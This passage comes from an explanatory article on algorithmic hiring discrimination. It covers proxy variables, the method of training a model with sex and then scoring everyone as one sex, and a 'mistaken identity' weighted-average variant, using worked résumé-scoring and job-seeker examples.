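Deletion also discards useful information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who observe that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable signs of group membership. In the example above, a model without the word could no longer use the fact that club captains had scored better than other women. Tschantz doubts that anyone could ban all proxies, because a rule broad enough to catch them would "disallow almost all classification".

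### Training with sex but deciding without it

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes proxy effects and keeps more accuracy than banning the contentious inputs. The developer includes the protected attribute in training so that the other inputs do not stand in for it. When the model makes decisions, it uses the same value of the attribute for everyone.

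The employer in the example would train the model on both sex and the word, then score every new applicant as a man. An applicant without the word would get 60 points, and one with it would get 64. Scoring everyone as a woman would give 50 and 54, which puts applicants in the same order. The finished system satisfies noninterference because it does not use the applicant's own sex. The employer uses data on sex only in training, to learn how much of the difference in past scores to attribute to sex rather than to the word.

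When an input affects men's and women's scores differently, the result depends on which sex everyone is treated as. In the Austrian job-seeker formula, for example, care duties counted only against women, so a mother could have a 45% chance of finding work and an otherwise identical father 52%. Treating everyone as a man would ignore care duties, and treating everyone as a woman would count them against fathers too. *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) describes a more general version called "mistaken identity", which gives everyone a weighted average of the scores for each group. With equal weights, both parents would get 48.5%.

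The employer still has to check what the model learned about the word. The word's 4-point bonus is available almost only to women, so men could fairly object if "men's chess club captain" earned nothing. The employer also needs to know the sex of past applicants, and it won't have this data if it chose not to record it.

The problem is more serious when the word itself triggered the bias in the training data. Suppose past recruiters read résumés without names and guessed an applicant's sex only from words like "women's". They gave 60 points to men and to women whose résumés did not reveal their sex, and 50 to women who used the word. A model trained on these scores would learn a penalty of 10 points for the word and none for sex, so fixing sex at one value would not change its scores. Comparing the model with and without sex, or training it on women alone, would wrongly suggest that the word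 was not a proxy. A paired query would still reveal the penalty. The employer should delete the word or, better, replace the biased scores with a fairer measure of how well people did the job.
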